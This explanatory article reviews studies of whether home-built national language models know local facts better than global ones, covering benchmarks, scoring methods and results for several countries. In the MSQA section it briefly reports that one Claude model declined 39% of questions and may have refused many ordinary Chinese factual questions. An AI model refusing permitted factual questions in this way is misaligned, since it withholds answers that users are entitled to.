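# Do national language models know local facts better than global ones?

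## What a sovereign model is and how knowledge of local facts is measured

A sovereign model is a large language model that a country's institutions or companies develop, usually with state support, and present as a national alternative to global models such as those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Countries with at least one include Switzerland, Spain, India, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Chile. A common reason backers give for the expense is that a model built at home should know the country's laws, institutions, history and customs better than a foreign one. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, has argued that sovereign AI "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history".

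Experiments can test whether national models know local facts better than global ones. The results depend heavily on how the national model was developed, which local facts the test covers, how answers are scored, and which foreign model is used for comparison.

### How a language model comes to hold a fact

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. The calculation uses adjustable numbers called parameters. A small model has a few billion of them, and a large one has hundreds of billions or more. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and an automatic procedure gradually adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. If many pages mention that Dante was born in Florence, these adjustments tend to make "Florence" the likely answer to a question about his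 birthplace, without anyone entering that fact individually. A model "knows" a fact roughly in the sense that its parameters make the correct answer likely.

How often a fact is repeated in the training data therefore matters a great deal. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject and the answer of each of thousands of trivia questions. BLOOM, an open model from that year with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when around ten documents supported the answer, and more than 55% when ten thousand did. Human annotators who were given the background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that rare facts are not simply harder. The team also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents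 relevant to a sample of the questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had many supporting documents, but barely changed on those with few, which the model had already answered poorly.

Those results came from English questions and models that are now several generations old, but newer work has found a similar pattern. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy rises with how often the training text mentions a person, place or thing and, less strongly, with how often it uses the particular name in the question. The effect of the name could matter for a town or public office that has one name locally and another in English.

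Size matters too. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, had 38 models list scholarly references on 24 topics, some with millions of publications and some with fewer than fifty, and ran every reference through an automatic checker. For 16 of the models they fitted this formula:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic (a stand-in for how much training text covers it), and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Parameters and topic coverage together explain 60% of the variation across four model families, and 74–94% within a single family.

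Because the two terms add, a model can compensate for less of one with more of the other. On a linear approximation, ten times the parameters raised the quality score by 0.22 to 0.24 in three of the four families, while ten times the literature raised it by about 0.08. The second figure probably understates the value of repetition, since a topic with ten times the literature also has far more separate works to remember. Still, the formula fits the comparison between national and global models fairly well, since the national model usually has a larger share of local text and the frontier model (one of the most capable general models of its time) usually has many more parameters.

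Collecting more web pages may not, on its own, help national models much. Kandpal and colleagues compared five independently assembled English text collections and found that they covered nearly the same trivia questions to nearly the same degree. If that holds for other languages, a national project needs to find text that the usual collections lack or give local text more weight than other developers do.

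### What counts as a sovereign model

There is no agreed definition. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, went through policy reports, industry memos, interviews and government programmes to see how people use the term, and settled on a working definition with three parts:

1. Domestic companies or institutions do most of the development, typically in line with a national AI agenda or with public money.
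2. The training data come from local sources, or the developers curate them to reflect the country's languages, culture and values.
3. The developers or their backers frame the model, openly or by implication, as a national alternative to the dominant, mostly English-centred models.

The requirement about training data is the hardest to check, because most developers of sovereign models do not disclose what they trained on. Chae and colleagues count France's Mistral and China's Qwen as sovereign partly because their makers test them on French or Chinese benchmarks. They also cite Mistral's name, which is that of a wind in southern France. An outsider can establish who built a model and how they present it, but often has to take it on trust that the training text was local.

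Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) traces part of the confusion over what "sovereign" means to earlier arguments over internet and data sovereignty, which never produced stable definitions either. In the "harder" sense, a sovereign country makes every component of its AI itself, which most countries cannot afford. In the "softer" sense, it depends on foreign suppliers but keeps some control over the terms. Most governments with model projects lean towards the softer sense. According to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, they mainly want to be able to run, modify and govern a model at home without depending on a foreign company's servers or licence.

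Developers build sovereign models in very different ways. Some train from scratch, starting with untrained parameters and choosing all the pretraining text themselves. Switzerland's Apertus, Spain's ALIA, Italy's Minerva and Malaysia's ILMU are examples. This approach is demanding; according to Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty*, the Swiss model required sustained public investment, strong coordination between institutions, and centralised capacity.

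Others adapt an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. They may continue its pretraining on new text, such as text in the national language, or fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples of the answers they want. Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia’s AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models* notes that adaptation takes less data, less computing power and fewer people than training from scratch. Greece's Krikri and Saudi Arabia's ALLaM started from Llama, made by the American company Meta, and Bulgaria's BgGPT started from a Mistral model. An adapted model can also be adapted again. Singapore's SEA-LION, itself adapted from foreign models, has served as a base for Indonesia's Sahabat-AI.

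Commercial national champions include Mistral in France, Alibaba (the maker of Qwen) in China, and Naver and LG in South Korea. They have the money to pretrain their own large models. Some also compete for customers worldwide, so a company's nationality may be a poor guide to how much of its models' training text is about its home country.

*Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the CNAS index held 50 government-backed language model projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 that disclosed how they built their models, 17 had trained from scratch, 19 had started from an open-weight model, and four had done both. An August update (CNAS, 2026) found that three-fifths of the foreign base models were American, with Llama still the most common.

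How a model was built affects how to interpret its test score. An adapted model keeps much of what its foreign base learned, so a good score on Greek history may owe more to Meta's pretraining than to the adaptation done in Athens. Checking this requires testing the unadapted base on the same questions. A model trained from scratch has no base model to inherit knowledge from or to be compared with.

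### Four kinds of question

"Local knowledge" covers several things that a test should distinguish. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of exam questions in 91 languages, sorts its questions by how the answer relates to a place.

| Kind of question | How the answer relates to a place | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Region-agnostic | It is the same everywhere | A law of physics |
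| Region-conditional | It changes with the country | The voting age |
| Region-anchored | It is a fixed fact about one region, with wide documentation, including in English | A major event in a country's history |
| Region-embedded | It is a fixed fact about one region, recorded mainly in local-language or specialised local sources | A traditional musical instrument |

Region-agnostic questions serve as a control. If a model does worse on physics in Greek than in English, the problem is probably its Greek. Region-anchored questions favour any large model with a broad English training set, since the answers are in English reference works. The case for a home model, one built for the country or region being tested, should be strongest on region-embedded facts, because a developer with local archives may have text that nobody else has used.

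Annotators used their judgement to classify facts as anchored or embedded. Their rule of thumb was whether major English-language reference sources reliably document the fact. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of availability to check it against.

On region-conditional questions, a model can also fail by answering for the wrong jurisdiction. *Beyond translation*, an article from EPFL, the Swiss university that led the work on INCLUDE, gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot in Greek about local traffic regulations and gets a reply in fluent Greek based on UK law. The model may still have the Greek rule in its parameters. The problem is worse in languages such as Spanish and Arabic, because the language of the question does not reveal which of many countries the user lives in.

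A national model might well do better here simply because it assumes the right country. If most of its training text comes from one country, it will apply that country's rules by default, which are the right ones for users there, even if it doesn't know more facts. It is reasonable to test models with or without naming the country in the question, but naming it removes this advantage, so only questions that leave it out can measure the effect.

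### Why a translated test misses local facts

For years, researchers usually tested models in languages such as Thai by translating English tests. MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions, now exists in dozens of languages, but its content remains centred on the United States. A high score on the Thai version is therefore good evidence that a model can read Thai, but no evidence that it knows Thai law.

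Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) built *MultiLoKo*, a test with 500 questions written from scratch for each of 31 languages. They drew paragraphs from the 6,000 most visited Wikipedia pages in each language. Annotators rated each topic from 1 (specific to the language, such as a Swedish singer unknown outside Sweden) to 5 (known worldwide, such as YouTube), and the team dropped topics rated above 3. Native speakers then wrote difficult questions with a single short answer. Other people reviewed the questions, and ambiguous ones were removed after two more people tried to answer them. Translators put the non-English questions into English and the English ones into the other 30 languages, so that the same model could be tested on questions written for a language and questions translated into it.

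For GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model of 2024, scores on local and translated questions in the same language could differ by as much as 22 points in one direction and 14 in the other. The 11 models in the study ranked the same on both sets, but this doesn't validate translated tests for comparing home and global models, because the ranking uses averages over all the languages. A home model's supposed advantage is in one language, and an average over thirty would hide it.

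MultiLoKo is a limited test of national knowledge because it groups questions by language rather than country, so its Spanish set does not separate Mexico from Spain. It also draws every fact from the most visited pages, which leave out much local knowledge, such as tax rules and village history. The exam papers used for INCLUDE cover more law and professional rules, and official statistics contain facts that rarely appear in prose. A home model could do well on questions from one of these sources and badly on questions from another.

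### Scoring the answers

In a multiple-choice test, the model picks from a list, which makes scoring easy but also lets guessing raise the score. With four options, as in the trivia benchmark of *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), random guessing scores 25% on average, which is called the chance level. If a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses at random on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 40% corresponds to knowing 20% of the answers.

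Even that correction overstates what models know, because they seldom guess blindly. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote five-option questions about news that broke after the chatbots' training had ended. Without web search, the chatbots scored 51–61%, compared with 20% for random guessing. Some of the questions touched on older background facts, but much of that score must come from ruling out implausible options.

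The alternative to multiple choice is a free answer, where the model has to produce the name, date or figure itself. When Suzgun and colleagues gave chatbots a day's questions in both formats, the best systems scored 11–13% lower without the options, and the average drop was 16–17%. The weaker chatbots dropped the most. If small national models behave the same way, multiple-choice tests make them look closer to frontier models than they are.

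Free answers are harder to grade. MultiLoKo accepts only an exact match with a reference answer, after some tidying, and this produced misleading scores for a few models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.8% on the English questions because its replies did not fit the required format. The chat version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B averaged 2.5%, against 19.7% for the base version, and the difference is unlikely to be all knowledge. Many newer tests use another language model to grade answers, which can accept a rounded figure or a different spelling, but any mistakes it makes affect the scores.

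In a closed-book test, the model answers from memory, without search or supplied documents. This is the right way to test whether a national model *knows* more, since a search engine would give both national and foreign models the same page. But it is less like how people use chatbots now. The chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested scored 51–61% without search and 89–97% with it.

Even with search, the chatbots were 79% accurate on the Hindi questions, compared with 89–91% for the other language services. When answering in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

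### Language effect and knowledge effect

A model may answer a local question in a local language incorrectly either because it never stored the fact, which is a knowledge effect, or because it stored the fact but fails to produce it in that language, which is a language effect. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of facts about Nigeria, illustrates the difference with a question about the country's total fertility rate in 2023. One model shows a language effect by giving the correct figure in English and a wrong one in Yorùbá, a major Nigerian language. Another shows a knowledge effect by getting the figure wrong in every language.

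To measure the knowledge effect and the language effect separately, a tester asks the same questions about different countries and in different languages. Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions correctly when they are about Britain and in English. It scores 35% when they are about another country but still in English, and 25% when they are about that country and in its own language. The knowledge effect is the 25 points lost by changing the country, and the language effect is the further 10 points lost by changing the language.

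Questions in English often fail to bring out every fact a model stores, though this arithmetic assumes that they do. On MultiLoKo's local questions, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored about 6 points higher in the local language than in English translation, and GPT-4o about 3 points higher, while one of Mistral's chat models scored 5 points lower. Of the questions the best models got right in at least one of the two languages, they got fewer than half right in both. These models date from 2024, but Romanou and colleagues find that the leading models of 2026 are still more accurate on regional facts in the original language. A model can therefore score low in English because it stores some facts only in the local language. Failure in both languages is better evidence that a fact is missing.

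The distinction matters to anyone paying for a national model because the remedies differ. More Yorùbá text on any subject may shrink a language effect, but a model will learn the fertility rate only from text that contains it, which could just as well be in English.

### Better than which model?

Whether a home model is "better" at local facts can mean two things. The first is whether it beats the best model available to the same user, whatever that model's size or origin. A ministry choosing a system for its staff, or a citizen with a question about pensions, needs to know this. The comparison makes no allowance for a small home model, such as one with 8 billion parameters.

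The other comparison is between the home model and a foreign model with a similar number of parameters. It comes closer to showing whether national training adds local knowledge, because neither model has much advantage in size. It also matters to hospitals or courts that have to run the model on their own machines and cannot fit a very large one.

Whether a national model appears to know local facts better can depend on which foreign model it is compared with. In tests by Chae and colleagues, Naver's HyperClovaX trailed GPT-4o on questions about Korea but beat the large French and Chinese models. A minister could therefore truthfully say that the national model outperforms foreign rivals, even though Koreans would get better answers from an American one.

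Matching models by size is difficult. Most companies behind the leading closed models do not publish parameter counts. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters are used for any given word, so it is unclear whether to match the total or the number active. Smith and colleagues left such models out of their main fit for the formula above. Two models of equal size may also differ in age by a year and in training data by trillions of words. Comparing an adapted model with the exact open-weight model it was built from has the fewest of these problems, because the two are the same size and differ mainly in the later training.

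## Home-built and foreign models compared across many countries

A result from a single country may reflect one unusually good or bad model, so the claim that home models know more local facts needs testing in several countries. Chae and colleagues ran what they believe is the first such comparison of sovereign models. They published it in October 2025 but tested models from 2024, so the scores are out of date. Newer studies show how far its findings still hold.

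### Home models against GPT-4o

The team gave ten models multiple-choice questions in English, French, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Norwegian. Eight of the models met the team's definition of sovereign, and the other two, GPT-4o and Meta's small Llama 3 8B, represented global models. The questions came from sources such as naturalisation tests, school exams and civil service exams. Each language had between 100 questions (English) and 227 (Thai). One Korean question asks which of four festivals was not a major holiday under the Joseon dynasty. Every model answered each set five times, and the scores are averages.

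| Questions | Largest home model tested | Home model | GPT-4o | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen2 72B (Alibaba) | 85.3% | 81.7% | +3.7 |
| French | Mistral 123B (Mistral) | 95.2% | 98.1% | −2.9 |
| Korean | HyperClovaX (Naver) | 71.7% | 87.6% | −15.9 |
| Thai | Typhoon 8B (SCBX) | 45.8% | 72.7% | −26.9 |
| Norwegian | Nordic Llama 3 8B (AI Sweden) | 61.4% | 95.1% | −33.7 |

The home-built model scored highest only in Chinese, where it led by four questions out of 109. In French it trailed by three questions out of 105, but those questions were too easy to show differences between large models, since even Naver's Korean model got 90% of them right. In the other three languages, GPT-4o led by a wide margin.

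The Norwegian "home" model is actually Swedish, built by Sweden's national AI centre for the Nordic languages. Chae and colleagues had first considered Viking, a Finnish family of models, but its 33-billion-parameter version scored only 31% in Norwegian. They put this down to a lack of instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. If they are right, the score is a poor measure of how many Norwegian facts Viking has learned.

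Qwen2 7B, with a tenth of the parameters, scored exactly the same as Qwen2 72B in Chinese but worse in all five other languages. The tie is odd because larger models usually remember more facts. The Chinese questions came from C-Eval, a public collection of exam questions on which Alibaba reports its models' scores. Qwen's training text may have contained these questions or similar ones, which would raise both models' scores without making them better informed about China.

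### Newer models on Chinese questions

*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 recent American and Chinese models on 1,064 free-response questions that native speakers wrote in 11 languages. The main score, F, is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on all questions and its accuracy on those it tried to answer. Declining a question therefore lowers the score less than answering it wrongly, but a model that declines too often still scores badly.

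On the 150 Chinese questions, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 56.8 and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Doubao 2.0 Pro, scored 55.7. The two are nearly tied, whereas Qwen2 led GPT-4o in 2024.

Chinese models still do better on Chinese questions than their general ability would suggest. Doubao scored 11 points higher in Chinese than overall, while Gemini scored 12 points lower. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by about five points overall but beat it by six in Chinese. Several Chinese models beat GPT-5.5 in Chinese, but Gemini scored slightly higher there than any Chinese model in the test.

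Some of these differences may have little to do with knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 11.3 in Chinese, while the previous version scored 43.9. The newer version declined 39% of questions across all languages, up from 18%, so it may have refused to answer many Chinese questions. The test also has ties to some of the models in it. Several of its creators work at ByteDance, and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded all the answers, including its own. The team also used GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and a Doubao model to find questions that were too easy, which could have made the final set harder for related models.

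### Home and foreign models of the same size

The Thai and Nordic models in the 2024 test had 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4o almost certainly has far more, though OpenAI has not said how many. Six of the ten models that Chae and colleagues tested had 7 to 8 billion parameters, so models of similar size can be compared.

| Questions | Small home model | Score | Best small foreign model | Score |
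|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen2 7B | 85.3% | Ministral 8B (France) | 55.0% |
| French | Ministral 8B | 86.7% | Qwen2 7B (China) | 89.5% |
| Korean | Exaone 3 7.8B | 44.8% | Qwen2 7B (China) | 42.8% |
| Thai | Typhoon 8B | 45.8% | Qwen2 7B (China) | 47.6% |
| Norwegian | Nordic Llama 3 8B | 61.4% | Llama 3 8B (US) | 62.4% |

At equal size, home and foreign models scored within three points of each other except in Chinese, where home models did better but the doubts about C-Eval apply. The 34-point deficit in Norwegian shrank to one point. The large gaps in the first table therefore probably come mostly from comparing small models with a big one.

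The Thai and Nordic models allow a closer comparison, because their developers built both by training Llama 3 8B further. Llama 3 8B scored 47.1% in Thai and 62.4% in Norwegian, so each adapted model did slightly worse than the original, by three questions in Thai and one in Norwegian. These differences are too small to conclude that adaptation destroyed local knowledge, but it didn't visibly add any. The Thai model even matched the Nordic one on the Norwegian questions.

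About a fifth of the Thai questions tested mathematics, science and other general subjects. Leaving them out does not help the home model, which then scores 50.9% against Llama's 53.7%.

Adaptation can also make a model worse in other ways. The Nordic model fell from 47% to 22% in Thai and from 97% to 83% in English, while Typhoon stayed within four points of Llama in every language. Both adapted models were also easier to trick into harmful answers. All these scores come from chat versions of the models, and poor chat tuning could lower a model's exam score even if it still held the same facts.

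A later Thai paper, *SiamGPT* (2025), reports a small gain from fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen3 32B on carefully selected Thai examples. The model's score on ThaiExam, the collection behind the Thai questions above, rose from 61.4% to 63.0%. This kind of fine-tuning mainly teaches a model how to respond, so a large increase in knowledge would have been surprising.

Models trained from scratch may gain more. Chen and colleagues gave their 84 French questions to two models with 1.7 billion parameters. CroissantLLM, trained with a focus on French, answered 11 correctly, while Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen3 answered three. The team treats this result as suggestive because the models differ in more than their share of French text. A 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral answered 19. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a vastly larger model, scored about 80 out of 100 on the same questions, so the home advantage at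 small sizes was far too small to make up for the difference in scale.

*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* reports something similar for continents. It tested 30 open-weight models on French-language quiz questions and used another model to label each question by continent. Among models below 20 billion parameters, those from Europe, Asia and North America tended to do best on questions about their own continent. With the larger models included, North American models averaged 53% on questions about Europe and European models 52%. Asian models came last even on questions about Asia, although there were only four of them and they had to answer in French.

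### What native speakers thought of the answers

Exams leave out much of what people want from a chatbot, so Chae and colleagues also asked 15 native speakers, two or three per country, to rate longer answers to questions about everyday situations, such as what to wear to a Korean wedding. The judges did not know which model had written each answer. They rated fluency, relevance and fit with local norms separately, each from 1 to 5.

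On local norms, GPT-4o did better than the main home model in all five non-English languages. The gap ranged from 4.9 against 4.8 in French to 5.0 against 1.8 in Norwegian. The Chinese judges rated GPT-4o above Qwen2, by 4.2 to 3.8, although Qwen2 had done better on the exam. Naver's model beat GPT-4o once, when the judges rated how well continuations of a Korean novel fitted Korean culture (4.7 against 4.3).

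Training Llama 3 8B on extra Thai text seems to have taught it to write better Thai without teaching it more about Thailand. The adapted model, Typhoon, scored 3.0 for fluency in Thai, while the original scored 1.0, the lowest possible mark. On local norms, however, Typhoon scored 3.0 and the original 3.5. In Norwegian, adaptation failed on both measures, with fluency falling from 2.6 to 1.3.

Thai, Norwegian and Chinese had two judges each, so one person's taste could move these averages a lot. Measured agreement between judges ranged from fair to moderate. The ratings deserve some weight where they agree with the exam results, as they do for Thai and Norwegian, but they can't settle a close comparison like the Chinese one.

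### Why scores from different countries are hard to combine

Results for individual countries don't show whether models in general have a home advantage, so Chae and colleagues compared the ten scores that models achieved in their developers' home languages with the 50 scores in other languages. The home-language scores averaged 77.3% and the others 65.0%. With so few scores and so much variation, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in nine (p = 0.108), so the result is not statistically significant.

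The comparison is also unfair because some sets of questions were much easier than others. The home scores include those of two American models, which got 97% and 100% on the English questions. Without them, the home average falls to 72.0%. A model that scores 90% in French and 60% in Thai may know France better than Thailand, or the French questions may have been easier.

The format of an exam can also affect scores. *EuraGovExam* (Kim, Gil and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on scanned images of more than 8,000 civil service exam questions from South Korea, Japan, Taiwan, India and the European Union. On average, a model's accuracy had 2.5 times as much variance between these five places as between 17 subjects, such as law and physics. Differences in local knowledge may not be the main cause. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88% on the Japanese questions and the newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 31%, although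 both scored about 96% on the Taiwanese ones. A loss of knowledge about Japan is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Kim and colleagues suspect the vertical text and small pronunciation marks on Japanese exam papers, but they could not separate reading errors from other mistakes. They also did not test any model built in the five places, so their results cannot show whether a home-built model would have done better.

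### Separating language skill from access to local facts

*The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model answers questions about a place better in the local language or in English, using a statistical model that allows for differences in difficulty. Raw accuracy mixes two effects. A model may have learned local facts from local text and find them more easily in that language, but it may also understand English better in general, which can hide the local-language advantage.

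They tested 79 models in 13 languages, from Chinese and Arabic to Nepali and Telugu, with two kinds of question:

- Culture-specific questions came from regional exam collections. Native speakers kept only those that required local knowledge, for example of a country's laws, history or food. There were between 73 (Japanese) and 1,000 (Chinese, Hindi and Korean) per language.
- Culture-agnostic questions, 2,058 in each language, came from a translated version of MMLU and needed no local knowledge.

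Each model answered both kinds of question in the local language and in English. Claude Sonnet 4 translated the culture-specific questions into English, and native speakers checked the translations and removed any that were less than good. The prompts for these questions named the country, so a model could not fail just by assuming the wrong country.

The team then fitted a Rasch model, a tool that exam boards use to compare people who sat different papers:

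P = σ(θ − b)

P is the probability of a correct answer, θ is the ability of the language model, b is the difficulty of the question, and σ is the S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). P is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher. A fitting procedure searches for the values of θ and b that best account for all the right and wrong answers.

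Each language model gets four abilities per language, one for each combination of question type and query language. A question keeps the same difficulty b in both languages, on the assumption that a good translation is no harder than the original. Written as log-odds, the formula becomes ln(P/(1 − P)) = θ − b. Subtracting the English version from the local version makes b disappear, which leaves only the difference between two abilities. Zhang and colleagues define three such differences:

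- LocalGap = θ(culture-specific, local language) − θ(culture-specific, English)
- GlobalGap = θ(culture-agnostic, local language) − θ(culture-agnostic, English)
- KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

GlobalGap measures how much better or worse the model handles the local language when local facts don't matter. Subtracting it from LocalGap is meant to isolate the part of the local-language advantage that comes from easier access to local facts.

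For the models in the main results, GlobalGap was negative in every language, averaging −0.79, so all of them answered general questions better in English. The gap was largest in Telugu and Nepali, which have relatively little digital text, and smaller in languages such as French and Chinese. KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of the combinations of model and language, meaning that the local language gave better access to local facts once the English advantage was removed.

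### Does the gap depend on where a model comes from?

Six Chinese models had an average LocalGap of +1.07 in Chinese, compared with +0.28 for models from elsewhere. If a model would answer a question correctly 60% of the time in English, a gap of +1.07 would raise that to about 81% in Chinese, and a gap of +0.28 would raise it to about 67%.

KnowledgeGap is LocalGap minus GlobalGap. The Chinese models had a LocalGap of +1.07 and a KnowledgeGap of +1.44, so their GlobalGap must have been −0.37. The other models had a LocalGap of +0.28 and a KnowledgeGap of +0.74, so their GlobalGap must have been −0.46. The two groups therefore had almost the same disadvantage in Chinese on general questions. Better general Chinese accounts for only 0.09 of the 0.79 difference between their LocalGaps, and KnowledgeGap accounts for the other 0.70.

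The same subtraction works for the other groups, with the home models' figure first in each cell:

| Models and language | Home models | LocalGap, home / other | GlobalGap, home / other | KnowledgeGap, home / other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models in Chinese | 6 | +1.07 / +0.28 | −0.37 / −0.46 | +1.44 / +0.74 |
| Emirati models in Arabic | 2 | +0.82 / −0.12 | −0.43 / −0.77 | +1.25 / +0.65 |
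| French models in French | 3 | +0.70 / +0.38 | −0.35 / −0.37 | +1.05 / +0.75 |
| European models in French, Polish, Dutch and Greek | 2 | +0.23 / +0.05 | −0.41 / −0.59 | +0.64 / +0.64 |

Home models had a larger KnowledgeGap than foreign models in Chinese (by 0.70), Arabic (by 0.60) and French (by 0.30). In Arabic they also handled the language better overall, which accounts for about a third of their advantage in LocalGap. The European models, two sizes of the multilingual EuroLLM, had no advantage in KnowledgeGap (a difference of −0.01 before rounding). Perhaps a model for a whole continent is trained on too little text about any one country to have an advantage there, but a different European project might do better.

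Zhang and colleagues also looked at five models that developers had adapted to a single language. In all five, LocalGap was positive and higher than the average for general models in the same language. GlobalGap was also closer to zero, as expected after extra training in the language. KnowledgeGap was 0.32 to 0.44 above average for two Greek models and a Polish one, but 0.16 below average for the Persian and Arabic models. The Arabic model, AceGPT, comes from China, so it is an adapted model but not a sovereign one.

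These comparisons measure each adapted model against the average of general models, not against its own base model. Part of the KnowledgeGap of Greece's Krikri, for example, may therefore come from its base, Llama. This makes the result weaker evidence about adaptation than the Thai and Nordic comparisons with Llama 3, although its statistics are more refined.

### What the gaps leave open

KnowledgeGap compares two query languages within one model, so a larger gap does not by itself show that a home model knows more. Suppose a home model answers 45% of questions about its country correctly in English and 65% in the local language, while a foreign model gets 80% and 82%. If the questions are equally difficult, the home model has a LocalGap of +0.82 and the foreign model has one of +0.13, even though the foreign model answers more questions correctly in both languages. A home model could have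 a larger gap because it recalls local facts poorly in English.

Finding out which models know more would require directly comparing their abilities on culture-specific questions in the local language. The Rasch model estimates these abilities, but Zhang and colleagues report the gaps by country of origin, not the abilities themselves. Their results support the narrower claim that home models depend more than foreign ones on being asked about local facts in the local language.

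Even the positive KnowledgeGap found in nearly every case has another possible explanation. The general questions were first written in English and the culture-specific ones in the local language. Models may do better on the original wording, either because translation makes a name or technical term unclear or because the public exam questions were in the training data. Either effect would lower GlobalGap and raise LocalGap, and so increase KnowledgeGap even if a model could recall the facts equally well in both languages. The checks by native speakers reduce the first problem but not the second. Chinese developers may also have trained on more Chinese exam material than others, which could account for part of their 0.70 advantage.

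For people who use foreign models, the choice of language may matter more than these averages suggest. The four closed models that Zhang and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered most culture-specific questions better in the local language than in English. But Romanou and colleagues found that, averaged over 22 models, asking in Spanish instead of English helped more with facts about some Spanish-speaking countries than about others.

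## French models tested on facts about France's regions

Even a country's own models may be much more accurate about some of its regions than others. *CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos et al., 2026) tested this with 3,132 multiple-choice questions about the 13 regions of European France, including Corsica. It evaluated 32 open-weight models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, 12 of which specialise in French, and three frontier models.

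### How the team built the test

The team collected French documents from public institutional repositories and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash write questions from them. The questions cover 12 themes, from local government and transport to farming and history. Each has one right answer, three plausible wrong ones and an "I don't know" option, which counts as wrong. A model that picked options at random would score 20%.

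One of the harder questions is which territory, annexed in 1768, kept using Italian in its notarial records until the mid-19th century. The options are Savoy, the County of Nice, Lorraine and Corsica. The language of old notarial records is obscure, but anyone who knows when France acquired Corsica can answer from the date. A good score therefore partly reflects general knowledge and reasoning.

Gemini wrote 4,354 questions. Two volunteers checked a quarter of them and judged 89% correct. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then screened the rest, using the volunteers' verdicts as a guide. It reworded some questions and looked for ones that mentioned a region without requiring any knowledge of it. This left 3,173 questions, including 190 that more than 90% of the open-weight models got wrong. Volunteers researched those again and removed 41, usually because sources conflicted or more than one answer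 was defensible. Only software has checked most of the remaining questions, so some probably still contain errors.

### Where the French models came from

The most successful French models in the test belong to the Luciole family, which has versions with 1, 8 and 23 billion parameters. The software company LINAGORA built them with the OpenLLM France consortium. Bpifrance, the state investment bank, funded the project under the government's France 2030 programme. The grant came from a call for projects to create "digital commons" for generative AI, including shared databases, according to *CDC des Pionniers de l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), the specification for a later state programme.

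The developers trained the 8-billion-parameter version from scratch on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer. OpenLLM-France's *Model Card for Luciole-8B-Base* reports about 5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text, 30% of it French and 42% English. That is about 1.5 trillion French tokens, but Hunter (2025) writes in *OpenLLM France* that careful filtering had left the project with only about 725 billion. Unless the team later found much more French text, it must have used the average French document about twice. Repeating documents is one way to give local text more weight when there is no more of it to collect.

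The chat version of Luciole-8B learned to follow instructions almost entirely from English examples, according to OpenLLM-France's *Model Card for Luciole-8B-Instruct-1.1*. Its knowledge of France therefore comes mainly from pretraining. OpenLLM-France also respects copyright and republishes its training data, and it accepts that this policy may reduce performance somewhat.

OpenLLM France also supported the work on CARTE, so it had an interest in French models doing well on the test. The results don't suggest a strong bias, since Luciole-8B scored slightly below a Chinese model of about the same size.

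### Models of similar size

Each score below is an average over three runs, with zero, one and three solved examples in the prompt. The last column covers a subset of 220 questions about regional French.

| Model | Built in | Parameters (billions) | All questions | Regional French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luciole-23B | France | 23.2 | 75.6% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | China | 9.0 | 72.8% | 76.2% |
| Luciole-8B | France | 8.1 | 70.8% | 74.1% |
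| Mistral Nemo | France | 12.2 | 70.8% | 77.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | US | 12.2 | 70.4% | 71.7% |
| EuroLLM-9B | Europe | 9.2 | 68.2% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | US | 8.0 | 67.7% | 71.4% |
| Gaperon-8B | France | 8.0 | 64.6% | 65.6% |
| Lucie-7B | France | 6.7 | 55.5% | 55.6% |
| CroissantLLM | France | 1.3 | 20.6% | 22.7% |

Luciole-23B had the highest score of the 32 open-weight models, but only one of the others has more parameters. That model, China's GLM-4.7-Flash, uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. Luciole-23B scored 4.8 points higher than the 8-billion-parameter version. If Qwen3.5 improved with size at the same rate, a 23-billion-parameter version would score about 77%, slightly more than Luciole-23B.

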